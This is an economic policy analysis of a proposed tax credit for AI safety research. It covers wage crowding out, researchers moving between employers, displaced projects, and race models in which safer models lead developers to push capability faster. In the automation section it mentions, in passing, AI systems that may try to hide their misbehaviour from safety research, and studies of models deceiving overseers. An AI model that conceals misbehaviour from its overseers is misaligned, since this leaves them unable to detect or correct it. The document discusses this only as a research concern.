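When a developer spends more on safety research, crowding out can take four forms. The developer may pay its researchers more without getting more work from them. It may hire researchers from another company or country, which moves research without increasing it. It may drop other projects to free up people and computers. And donors or governments that used to fund the same research may stop because the developer now pays for it.

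In most industries, economists count displaced research as a loss, since other people would have benefited from it. A safety credit is unusual because its supporters would welcome the displacement of some capability research.

| | If it affects capability research | If it affects other safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for the same people | Partly the aim, if capability teams can afford fewer staff | A loss for laboratories that get no credit but have to match the pay |
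| Research moves elsewhere | Neutral for the world if the same work continues | Neutral if the work stays the same, a loss if an independent tester becomes a developer's employee |
| Developers drop other projects | The aim | A loss if the dropped project was worth more |
| Outside funders withdraw | The aim, if a government moves its own money from capability to safety | A loss, unless they switch to safety research that no developer would fund |

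### Higher pay for the same people

Research budgets go mostly to salaries, and new scientists take years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to show that when the federal government spends more on research, a significant part of the money goes to higher pay. He concluded that conventional estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Correcting for this means dividing the estimates by 1.3 to 1.5, so higher pay would account for 23 to 33 percent of the apparent increase in research.

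Pay rose most for scientists in defense-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. It also quotes Goolsbee's point that government research raised the going rate for companies without federal money, such as computer makers, which had to pay their electrical engineers more. A safety credit would also concentrate demand on one small specialty, and nonprofit laboratories, like the computer makers, would have to pay more without getting the subsidy.

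How much of the money pay absorbs depends on how readily people enter the field. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts η percent more researchers. The wage bill then rises by about 1 + η percent, and the share of the increase that goes to higher pay is

1 / (1 + η)

Higher salaries absorb half of the increase in the wage bill if η, the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay, is 1, and about 30 percent if η is 2.3. Suppose a credit leads a developer with 250 safety researchers, each earning $400,000, to raise its wage bill from $100 million to $125 million. If η is 2.3, it ends up with about 292 researchers earning $428,000 each. At the old salary, the same money would have paid for 312.

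*Defensive Hiring*, a study of American patents from 1970 to 2019, suggests a much weaker response. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14 percent. The response also weakened over time, from 0.17 percent before 1996 to 0.07 percent afterwards. If safety researchers responded to pay this weakly, almost nine tenths of the extra money would go to higher pay. But the value of a patent isn't a salary, and inventors may receive little of it, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic.

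Goolsbee studied federal spending, whereas Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) studied the Dutch tax incentive in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* With company data from 1997 to 2004, they estimated how research pay responded to the share of the wage that the scheme covered. The elasticity was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. The fraction of extra subsidy that goes into pay also depends on the share already covered, so an elasticity of 0.2 doesn't mean that a fifth of the subsidy went into pay. If the scheme covers 20 percent of a €100 wage and the share rises by a tenth, to 22 percent, pay rises to €102. The subsidy grows by €2.44, and €2 of that goes into higher pay. If the scheme instead covers 40 percent at first and the share rises by a tenth, the subsidy grows by €4.88, and about two fifths of that goes into higher pay.

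*The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that direct subsidies in a panel of OECD countries raised research spending by 20 to 30 percent more than they raised research employment. If higher pay explains the whole gap, it absorbed 17 to 23 percent of the extra spending. However, VoxEU's *Effectiveness of R&D tax incentives in OECD economies* reports that an earlier stage of the OECD project by Appelt and colleagues, which covered 20 countries, found no effect of tax incentives on pay.

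The OECD result is more reassuring for a general credit, which spreads its money over many occupations, than for a safety credit, which would resemble the defense spending that raised physicists' pay. The size of the likely claimants also matters. Lehr (2025), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, finds that American companies have to offer more to attract more inventors, and that large employers have the most power to hold pay down by hiring fewer people. A large developer that wants ten more safety researchers may therefore have to raise pay for the hundreds it already employs. But Lehr's model suggests that such companies employ too few researchers, so a subsidy that raised both pay and hiring could correct part of that shortage.

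Higher pay transfers money from taxpayers to researchers, so it isn't wasted in the way that money spent on a useless experiment is. Over several years, it may also persuade more students to enter the field. A government that wants quicker results could also pay for training. SSTI's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* summarizes the argument that governments must increase the number of scientists and engineers, not just raise the pay of existing ones.

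### Research that moves

The clearest evidence of research moving instead of growing comes from American states, which began offering their own research credits in 1982. By 2006, 32 states had one. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* compared states' research between 1981 and 2004. Companies eventually did 3 to 4 percent more research in a state that raised its effective credit rate by one percentage point, but the state lost about as much when competing states raised theirs by a point. The credits therefore left the national total essentially unchanged.

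Wilson got similar results whether he identified a state's competitors by distance, by the technologies their inventors patented or by their mix of industries. But even his more precise estimates, which put the net effect on national research near zero, don't rule out that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research in every state would raise national research by about 4 percent.

A national credit should lose less this way, because companies can move a laboratory to another state more easily than to another country. But Wilson warned that the large multinationals that do most American research may also find it fairly easy to move abroad. If an American safety credit followed the general credit and excluded foreign research, a developer with safety teams in London and San Francisco would have a reason to move jobs to California. The move would make little difference to the world, since a published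 method for detecting deception works equally well wherever its inventors live, but American taxpayers would have paid for research that was already being done. If Britain then introduced its own credit in response, both governments would pay and the researchers might stay where they were.

Credits can also move people and companies. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of about 20 years of research, describes a study by Moretti and Wilson. They found that state credits attracted star biotechnology scientists, with a weaker effect on patenting by scientists who already lived in those states. The review also covers work by McShane and Merih, who found that credits encouraged large companies to buy start-ups. A start-up without taxable profit may be unable to use a credit, while its new owner can, so the start-up's research may grow after the sale.

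In AI, the acquisition target might be a start-up that tests models for several developers. If one of them bought it, the start-up's engineers would probably get more computing power, but the other developers would lose an independent tester and the public would lose an outside opinion on the buyer's models. A safety credit that paid the start-up in cash would remove this reason to sell.

### Projects that developers drop

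In *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp and Newell (2012) asked whether energy research displaces other research. They found that growth in energy research didn't draw money away from industries that did none. Within companies, however, more patents on alternative energy came with fewer patents of other kinds. They attributed this to companies pursuing the most profitable research, not to a shortage of money.

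Why the energy companies dropped projects matters for AI. If they had done so because they ran out of money, an AI developer with billions from investors could expand its safety research without dropping other work. But even a rich company moves its best people when one line of research becomes more profitable than another.

In their 2009 draft, Popp and Newell estimated that each new alternative energy patent displaced about one other patent in a sample of 31 companies. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only some versions of their model, and a separate analysis of 13 companies working on car technology found no clear displacement. They also tentatively attributed the displacement to a shortage of money, an explanation they rejected in the published article.

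The draft has more detail on which research lost out. Popp and Newell sorted the patents of 12 oil refiners by subject. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of these patents, refining tended to make up a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.70. For well drilling, the correlation was −0.65 between 1973 and 1987. Some negative correlation is unavoidable because the shares must add up to 100 percent, but the correlation between alternative energy and pollution control was weaker, at −0.39. The draft says displacement may be "a desired policy effect", since a government that wants cleaner energy has little reason to regret less research on extracting oil.

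A safety credit would have the equivalent effect if it led a developer to move ten engineers from improving a model's math skills to making it refuse dangerous requests. It would have the opposite effect if those engineers came from an interpretability project that didn't qualify for the credit. Oil refining and solar power are also much easier to tell apart than capability and safety research, so the energy companies had less opportunity to relabel one as the other.

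Regulation can displace research too. The draft cites a survey by Roediger-Schluga (2003) of Austrian companies that had to meet new standards for volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. Most of the companies cancelled or postponed other research projects to do more environmental research. The law required them to act, so a credit that only makes safety research cheaper would probably displace less research.

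Economists usually judge such a shift by comparing how useful the two kinds of research are to other people. Later patents cited the alternative energy patents more often than they cited the companies' other patents, and the citations came from a wider range of technologies. By that standard, the shift was probably worthwhile, although the draft found no advantage over the patents that alternative energy was most likely to displace. The same measure would mislead a government that subsidized AI safety, since other developers may cite and build on a capability result because it makes dangerous systems easier to create.

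In climate models, the estimated benefit of extra research depends heavily on assumptions about displacement. Nordhaus (2002), as the draft describes his work, assumed a fixed supply of researchers, so every new energy researcher had to leave another field. In his model, technological change caused by climate policy adds little. Buonanno and colleagues (2003) assumed that energy research and other research support each other, and found a larger benefit. Anyone forecasting the effect of a safety credit has to make a similar assumption, without data on AI developers to base it on.

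### When public money draws private money in

Governments can also pay for safety research directly, as Britain does through the fund that its AI Security Institute set up. This could lead companies and donors to spend less of their own money. In 2000, David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of studies on whether this happens and found the evidence mixed.

Later evidence is more favorable. Fornaro concludes that both grants and tax credits raise total research rather than just replacing private money. He cites a 2014 survey by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues, in which about 60 percent of studies found that public support attracted private money, and a 2015 review by Becker, which found less favorable results in older studies. But Dimos and colleagues (2016), who combined 52 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, found that public money increases private research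 only weakly, though they could reject the claim that it reduces it.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides some of the strongest evidence that public money attracts private money. Because governments may fund industries that are already growing, the study isolates the effect of government funding by using changes in defense research, which depend largely on wars and politics. In OECD industries and French companies, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, the reverse of what Wilson found for state tax credits. An abstract of the study quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump* attributes the increase to actual hiring and not just higher labor costs.

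Some studies, however, suggest that public research can displace companies' own research. In Wilson's data, a 10 percent increase in federally funded research in a state preceded a fall of about 0.5 percent in companies' own research there. Wolff and Reinthaler found that university research significantly displaced business research, while research in other public institutions had no effect. But according to Fornaro's summary, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) found that companies close to newly funded academic clusters increased their research. The effect seems to depend largely on whether a public laboratory produces knowledge that companies can use or hires the people they need.

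Grants and credits can have different effects because an agency picks the projects that get grants and the developer picks the ones that get credits. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on a monitor for its AI agents. If an agency gives it a $10 million grant for the monitor, the developer can move its own $10 million outside safety research, and safety research doesn't grow. If the agency instead picks a $10 million study that the developer would never have funded, all of the research is new. With a 25 percent credit, the developer has to spend its own money first, so the government can waste at most $2.5 million on the monitor, but a study that is worth nothing to the developer still won't happen.

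The value of a grant therefore depends on the officials who award it. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten suggests rewarding program managers who choose socially valuable projects, but not those who fund projects that companies would do anyway. He admits this would be difficult, since someone would have to know what the companies would have done without the grant. Officials also like to show successes, and commercially promising projects succeed more often.

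Tax credits and grants also favor different kinds of research. VoxEU reports that tax incentives raise experimental development almost twice as much as they raise research, while direct funding does more for research that may not lead to a product soon. For AI safety, this suggests using a credit for filters, monitors and jailbreak resistance, and grants for studies of how future models might deceive their overseers. However, in a Finnish study that Fornaro describes, Takalo and colleagues (2026) estimate that application costs make grants harmful on balance, while credits are beneficial because they reach more companies. A safety credit with five or ten large claimants would not have that wider reach.

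### Where would the people come from?

No official statistics count AI safety researchers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and about 500 on other safety work, such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By these estimates, the technical field grew by about 100 people a year. The numbers depend on which organizations he counted, and they predate the incidents of July 2026, so the field has probably grown since.

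Suppose that half of the 600 technical researchers work for developers that can claim a 25 percent credit. With an elasticity between 0.2 and 1, those developers would want to hire between 15 and 75 more people if pay stayed the same. The field has recently grown by about 75 people every nine months. If half of the 75 hires came from universities, nonprofits and government institutes, those employers would lose about one in eight of their 300 researchers.

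A credit open only to taxpaying companies would give developers an advantage in that competition. For a researcher who earns $400,000, it would be worth $100,000 a year to the employer, or $79,000 if the law reduces the ordinary deduction. A charity that pays the same salary would get nothing because it owes no income tax. A government institute might be unable to raise its offer because of its pay scales.

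The loss would remain even if the researcher ran the same experiments in the new job. An evaluator who moves from a public institute to a developer may gain access to stronger models and more chips, but may also need permission to publish an unfavorable result. The institute would have fewer people to check the developer's claims, possibly including its claims for the tax credit.

Developers could instead recruit from their own capability teams, as supporters of the credit would hope. If those teams were 20 times the size of the safety teams, they would have 6,000 people in this example, and moving 75 would take just over 1 percent of them. This larger pool is the best reason to think that the supply of safety researchers is more flexible than the field's small size implies, since many of the skills are the same. New arrivals would still need guidance from experienced people, who are scarce.

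Congress could make the competition fairer by letting nonprofits use the credit against payroll tax, which most of them owe even though they pay no income tax. It could also count the full amount a developer pays a university or an independent laboratory, instead of the 65 percent the general credit usually allows. In Agrawal and colleagues' Canadian study, spending on contractors responded more than spending on wages, so the second change might send a good deal of money to universities and laboratories, though a laboratory that depends on developers' contracts isn't fully independent.

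### Work that developers would soon do anyway

Some AI safety funders argue that donors should avoid funding research a developer is likely to produce within a few months. Developers do some safety work for commercial reasons, since they need products that behave well and want to avoid embarrassing incidents. If a donor pays for a better jailbreak filter, the developer can use it and do less of that work itself. The donor has then saved the company money without making its models safer. The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened these commercial reasons, so developers may now do more of the work that donors used to fund.

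In a harsher version of the argument, preventing small failures could achieve nothing in the long run. Visible failures make companies and governments take the risk seriously, so research that prevents small failures may also delay the public pressure that would have led to better protection against large ones.

One reply is that the extra research may come sooner or be better than what developers would have done anyway. A filter released six months earlier gives people six more months of protection. A developer under commercial pressure may also settle for a technique that improves its test scores, while a researcher who worries about the worst outcomes might look for the failures those tests miss. Published research can also help several developers, including those that would have done little themselves.

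The warning-sign argument is even weaker as a guide to policy. A government that followed it would accept harm it could prevent in return for a political reaction that may never come, or may produce a bad law. After a serious incident, politicians also need techniques they can require, and someone must already have developed them.

The main argument remains a serious problem for a tax credit, since the credit would pay the developers themselves. Research on jailbreak resistance is easy to certify and already has commercial value, so companies would probably file many claims for it. The credit would have more effect if it favored research with little commercial value, such as studies of deception in future models. But a 25 percent credit may be too small to make such studies worthwhile to a company.

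The credit could also influence donors. Suppose a foundation gives $20 million a year for jailbreak research and stops once developers can claim the credit. If it moves the money to interpretability research at universities, safety research as a whole benefits. If it decides that the government is now funding AI safety adequately and gives the money to malaria programs instead, the field loses $20 million. If the credit produces 80 cents of new spending per dollar of forgone tax, the government would have to give up $25 million to replace that money. The studies of defense research and grants measure how companies respond to public money, so they are little help in predicting what a foundation would do.

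### AI systems as safety researchers

A shortage of people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. The paper also points out that developers could run many automated researchers in parallel, around the clock, for as long as they had the computing power.

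Automation would change where a credit's money goes. Suppose a safety project spends $8 million on staff and $2 million on computing, and 30 percent of any increase in staff spending goes to higher pay. If the project grows in the same proportions, higher pay absorbs 24 percent of the extra money. If automation reverses the proportions, higher pay absorbs only 6 percent.

The developer would then need more chips, which are scarce too. The industry can't make many more in the short run, so extra demand would raise the price of computing or displace other work. If safety research took the chips from capability research, that would be the intended result. But a credit that follows the general credit's rules gives the developer nothing for using chips it owns, so it would subsidize the people, who would matter less, and leave out much of the computing.

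Automation may also favor capability research. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior. An automated researcher can try a thousand ways to raise a model's mathematics score and keep the best, but some of its attempts to make a model honest may only make the dishonesty harder to detect. People would have to check the results, and automated researchers produce experiments much faster than people can review them. Experienced reviewers might therefore stay scarce even if ordinary research staff did not.

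Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they have, how they divide computing among uses, and whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capability research. A government could use the same records to see what a credit displaces. If a developer's safety team doubled its computing after the credit began, the records would show whether the extra computing came from other safety projects, capability training or newly bought chips.

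### From 80 cents to 56

With an elasticity of 1 and a 25 percent credit on all safety spending, each dollar of forgone tax brings 80 cents of extra spending. If higher pay absorbs 30 percent of that, the amount of extra research is

0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56

For $100 million in tax credits, developers would spend another $80 million on safety. Of that, $24 million would go to higher pay, and the remaining $56 million would fund research those developers would not otherwise have done.

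The 80 cents is in one respect the less certain of the two numbers, because it is at the top of the range that seems reasonable for large developers. With an elasticity of 0.2, the figure is 19 cents, or about 13 cents after removing 30 percent.

The 30 percent comes from the middle of Goolsbee's range, which would leave 53 to 62 cents of the original 80. He studied federal spending in the last century, when salaries took most research money. Wolff and Reinthaler's estimates would leave 62 to 67 cents, and the OECD finding of no wage effect would leave all 80. If safety researchers were as hard to attract as the inventors in *Defensive Hiring*, only about 10 cents would remain. A developer that spends most of its safety budget on computing should lose less, unless the price of computing rises along with pay.

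The 56 cents also includes research that would otherwise have been done at universities, at nonprofits or in other countries. If that research made up a quarter of the total, the worldwide gain in safety research would be 42 cents. The quarter is an illustration, since no study has measured the share for AI. Safety research that displaced capability work would still count in full, because it would add to the worldwide amount of safety research.

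## Whether a safety credit also speeds capability research

A safety credit could add to capability research rather than displace it, even if the law perfectly distinguished safety research from capability research and every developer claimed honestly. The credit gives a developer cash, which it can spend on anything. If the safety research succeeds, fast development also becomes less dangerous for the developer and therefore more attractive. Safety work can also make a model more capable as a side effect, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that pursuing safety sometimes brings AI risks closer, but that problem concerns which projects qualify for the credit.

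### Freed cash

Take a developer that spends $100 million a year on safety and receives a 25 percent credit on all of it. With an elasticity of 0.2, it raises its safety spending to $105 million and collects about $26.3 million. Safety now costs it $78.8 million of its own money, so it has $21.2 million left over. If S is the original safety budget, c the rate of the credit and ε the elasticity, the freed cash is

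c × S × (1 − ε × (1 − c))

With an elasticity of 1, the developer frees only $6.3 million, and above about 1.33 it frees nothing. The credit therefore frees the most cash for the developers that respond to it least.

Whether the cash reaches capability research depends on why the developer wasn't already doing more of it. A company that can raise billions from investors has presumably funded every capability project it thinks worth the cost. Another $21 million doesn't make the rejected projects any better, so the money is more likely to benefit shareholders or reduce the company's borrowing. A developer that can't finance a promising training run will probably spend the money on it. The credit is most likely to fund capability research at second-tier developers that train their own models and struggle to raise capital. A start-up that only builds testing tools may be just as short of money,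 but it has no capability research to expand.

The sums are also small. If the developer spends 50 times as much on capability as on safety, $21 million adds 0.4 percent to a capability budget of $5 billion. The money may not buy more computing straight away. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic says that demand for its computing has historically exceeded capacity, and that it buys most of its capacity under multi-year commitments made well in advance. Anthropic also calls its computing "a single, fungible pool", so chips it acquired for safety research could later train a more capable model.

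### A race between two developers

The effect of safer models on the pace of development could be larger, because it changes the return on the whole capability budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide a model for thinking about it. Each developer buys computing and divides it between safety, X, and performance, Y. Its performance p and its safety s are

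p = B × Y^β

s = A × X^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means a 4/5 probability of avoiding one. The exponent θ describes how much harder a more capable model is to keep safe. If θ is 1, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers the odds by about 1 percent.

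The developers then compete for a prize. Each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so two equal developers each have a one-half chance. In the main version of the model, no one gets the prize if a disaster occurs at any developer, and the disaster may cause further losses.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, when computing becomes more expensive for everyone, developers buy less of it for both safety research and performance. This improves safety only if the lower performance reduces risk by more than the lost safety research increases it. Multiplying X and Y by the same number k multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by k^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half and θ is 2, doubling both kinds of computing cuts the odds by 29 percent. If θ is one half, it raises them by 19 percent. More expensive computing therefore makes identical developers safer only when θ is greater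 than α/β. Jensen and colleagues could not prove this in general, so they checked it by solving the model for many sets of values.

Nobody appears to have measured θ for the most advanced models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can reduce performance, that some designs may improve both safety and performance, and that developers should measure the trade-off on realistic tasks. But that trade-off concerns the choice between two designs, whereas θ concerns whether progress itself makes safety harder.

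### When only safety research gets cheaper

The model has one price for all computing, while a safety credit would lower the price of X but not the price of Y. Jensen and colleagues don't work out that case, so the calculations that follow are inferences from their equations.

Hold the rival's choices fixed, and suppose that a disaster costs the developer the prize but nothing more. If q is its chance of winning, a 1 percent rise in performance is worth 1 percent of

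Prize × [ s/(1 + s) × q × (1 − q) − θ × s/(1 + s)² × q ]

The first term is the gain from a better chance of winning, which has value only if no disaster happens. The second is the penalty for making the model more dangerous. Suppose the prize is $10 billion, q is one half and θ is 1. (The rival's own disaster risk would shrink all the figures in the same proportion, so it can be left out.) At odds of 4, a 1 percent increase in performance makes the first term worth $20 million and the penalty $8 million, so the developer gains $12 million.

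Now suppose safety research raises the odds of avoiding disaster from 4 to 9, which raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9. The value of winning rises by an eighth, which lifts the first term to $22.5 million, and s/(1 + s)² falls from 0.16 to 0.09, which cuts the penalty to $4.5 million. The developer now gains $18 million from the same 1 percent, 50 percent more than before, so it will want to spend more on performance. Economists call this risk compensation and usually compare it to drivers going faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

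A developer that fears disaster more would respond more strongly. If a disaster also cost it $5 billion, its gain from the extra performance would rise from $4 million to $13.5 million, because fear of disaster had been holding it back.

If α is one half, raising the odds from 4 to 9 would take about five times as much safety computing, which is much more than a credit could produce. The table shows more realistic changes. It assumes two identical developers that respond to each other and lose nothing beyond the prize in a disaster, with α and β at one half, θ at 1 and starting odds of 4. A 25 percent charge is a tax that raises the price of performance computing by a quarter.

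| Policy for both developers | Safety computing | Performance computing | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | No change | No change | 64.0% |
| All computing 25 percent cheaper | +33% | +33% | 64.0% |
| 25 percent credit for safety only | +29% | +8% | 66.2% |
| 25 percent charge on performance only | −3% | −15% | 65.7% |
| Credit and charge together | +25% | −9% | 67.8% |

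The safety credit speeds up capability research here, but it still makes disaster less likely. If the developers had added the same safety computing without changing performance, the chance of avoiding disaster would have been 67.1 percent. Risk compensation cancels about 30 percent of the safety gain.

In this example the developers begin by spending one and a half times as much on performance as on safety. For that ratio to be 50 in the model, developers must put their own chance of causing a disaster at about 1 percent. The credit can't reduce their fear much because they have little to begin with, so it raises their performance computing by only 0.4 percent and their safety computing by just over a fifth. But on budgets of $2 billion for performance and $40 million for safety, those increases amount to about $7 million of extra capability research and almost $9 million of extra safety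 research.

### What could reverse the effect

A shortage of chips could make a safety credit slow capability research instead of speeding it. In the model, developers can buy as much computing as they like at a fixed price. If a developer's supply is fixed for the next year, any chips it adds to safety research have to come from customers or from capability research, no matter how attractive moving faster has become. Competition for experienced researchers works in the same direction.

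Some safety research also shows a developer that its odds are worse than it believed. Suppose it believes they are 9, and a dangerous-capability evaluation shows that they are 4. Its gain from 1 percent more performance then falls from $18 million to $12 million, so the research slows the developer down. This is another reason for a credit to cover evaluations.

Rivals' reactions are harder to predict. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing for a single developer can make the outcome less safe, because competitors take fewer safety precautions to keep up. A subsidy reliably helped only when it was large enough to put the others practically out of the race. People may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to develop AI less safely, although they were playing a game and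 did not run AI companies.

A nonrefundable safety credit could accidentally create this kind of imbalance because it would leave out loss-making developers, which may already be behind.

### Rewards that make safe developers faster

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied rewards designed to speed up development. In their model, developers that skip safety precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster, and developers copy whichever approach has been most successful. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the group settles on safe development when the risk of disaster is above 78 percent. Below 33 percent, everyone is better off taking the risk. Between those levels, the group would do better if everyone took precautions, but developers drift towards skipping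 them.

A safe developer can reward another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds up the recipient and slows down the giver. In one of the paper's examples, the recipient gains 3 units of speed and the giver loses 1.5, where a safe developer's normal speed is 1. Such rewards make development faster and also safer, because by the paper's formula, developers that give them can compete with unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 44 percent, rather than 78 percent.

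Punishment, the alternative to rewards, slows unsafe developers. In the middle range of risk, it usually worked at least as well as rewards, except when rewards were expensive to give but very effective for their cost. But when the risk was low, strong punishment stopped fast development that would have benefited everyone, and rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be more effective once the risk is known to be high.

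In the model, developers reward one another, and those that accept rewards without giving any do best, so few keep giving. A government credit would avoid that problem. But developers in the model reward only those that always take precautions, whereas a tax credit would pay any developer with a qualifying safety project, even one that was reckless in everything else. Jensen writes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 model, that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. He thinks subsidies that depend on conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

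### Five times the safety research, at racing speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the most striking figures. It models three developers racing from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide a growing stock of computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous, so slower progress leaves more time to learn. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the prize for all three.

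At the start, each developer gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research and 5 percent to safety. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan then requires every developer to give a larger share to safety. Gan also compares the race with a scenario in which all developers face the same limit on capability research, set at the level that would be best for them jointly.

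| Safety share | Capability share in the race | Catastrophe, racing | Catastrophe, common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

As safety improves, the developers put more computing into capability research. With a 25 percent safety share, they put all their remaining computing into it and leave none for customers. Gan's formulas imply that the probability of catastrophe would have been about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent. The extra capability research therefore cancels just over a quarter of the reduction in risk, close to the 30 percent in the two-developer example.

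Most of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent arises instead because a developer that slows down alone may lose the prize, and because it bears only a third of the extra risk that its speed creates. At the starting safety share, it accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common limit, no developer loses its place by slowing, so a reduction of a quarter of a point is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the about 8 points between these two thresholds.

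The common limit in this comparison is extreme. With a 5 percent safety share, it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing and lengthens the 18 months to 69. If the limit could delay the finish by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent, not far below the probability with a 25 percent safety share and no limit.

Gan chose many of the inputs instead of estimating them. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common limit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also makes it too easy for developers to move computing into research,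 because they earn nothing from customers during the race. A real developer that cut off its customers would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

The direction of these results seems more reliable than their size. Safety research lowers the risk, faster development offsets part of the benefit, and the race continues. A 25 percent tax credit would have a much smaller effect than the change in Gan's experiment. With an elasticity of 1, it would raise a 5 percent safety share to 6.25 percent, and interpolating between Gan's results gives a probability of catastrophe of about 73 percent.

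### Customers or capability research?

If a developer can't get more chips, it matters where the extra computing for safety research comes from. Gan's paper on allocation considers a regulator who controls one developer and wants to reduce risk with the least harm to customers. Taking computing from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that becomes available once that research is finished.

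The answer depends on how much of that freed computing customers could use. In the baseline, customers are the cheaper source if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of all computing afterwards; otherwise, capability research is. If capability research takes up more than 64 percent of computing to begin with, it is the cheaper source however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that capability research is the cheaper source, although the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work.

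A credit pays the same amount whether the developer takes resources for safety research from capability research or from serving customers. A developer in a race has good reason to protect its capability research and let customers wait. In that case, the credit would fund safety research without slowing capability research.

The timing of safety work also affects the risk. When customers supply the extra computing at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Concentrating the safety work early in the period lowers that probability to 51 percent at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. This suggests a credit that starts high and falls over time. But the result comes from the same illustrative scenario as the race, here without any response from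 rivals.

### A charge on capability research

The government could pair the credit with a charge on capability work. In the two-developer example, the charge alone slightly reduced safety computing, because less capable models left less risk for extra safety research to remove. Adding the credit more than offset this reduction, and the combination gave the best result in the table.

A charge on capability research could also pay for the credit. For a developer with $2 billion of capability research and $40 million of safety research, a 0.5 percent charge would cover a 25 percent credit. But a charge that small would hardly slow capability research. If the elasticity is 0.2, the charge would have to be about 25 percent to reduce capability research by 5 percent, and this developer would pay about $475 million a year. A government willing to impose a charge that large could probably also pass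 a direct limit.

The charge would also make relabelling more profitable, because moving a dollar from the capability heading to the safety heading would earn the 25-cent credit and avoid a 25-cent charge. Developers might move training runs abroad, and the charge would fall on useful research in medicine or engineering as well as on dangerous work.

### Withdrawing general research relief

The US government subsidizes capability research through the general research credit, so a safety credit would have to compete with another subsidy. Withdrawing the general credit from capability work would remove that competing subsidy without a new tax. If $1 billion of the developer's research qualifies and earns a 7 percent credit in the long run, the government would save $70 million a year, seven times the $10 million safety credit.

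The effect on the pace of research would be modest. Losing a 7 percent credit raises the cost of research by about 7.5 percent. With the elasticities that seem reasonable for large developers, that would reduce research by 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The largest training runs might not change, since the general credit doesn't cover chips that a developer owns. A developer without taxable profit would lose little at first.

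Congress would also have to define capability research, which is no easier than defining safety research. Congress could limit the damage by keeping the general credit for projects that are clearly neither. Small AI companies that pose little danger would still need an exemption, because they respond to research credits more than large companies do.

### Audits and fines

Audits and fines would cost the government less than a credit, but they would reduce developers' profits, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* treats as a drawback. Lower profits may be an advantage to someone worried about the pace of development. In Gan's model, when the prize fell from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, racing developers cut capability research from 50 to 8.4 percent of their computing, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 48.7 percent.

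*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* deals with everyday failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes perfect enforcement. A fine can't do much to deter a company from causing a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway, so audits before release matter more for the worst risks. The paper does offer one argument for a subsidy, which is that a model provider's safety work benefits all the businesses that use the model, but their fees don't fully reward the provider for it. A government could therefore finance part of the subsidy by taxing those businesses.

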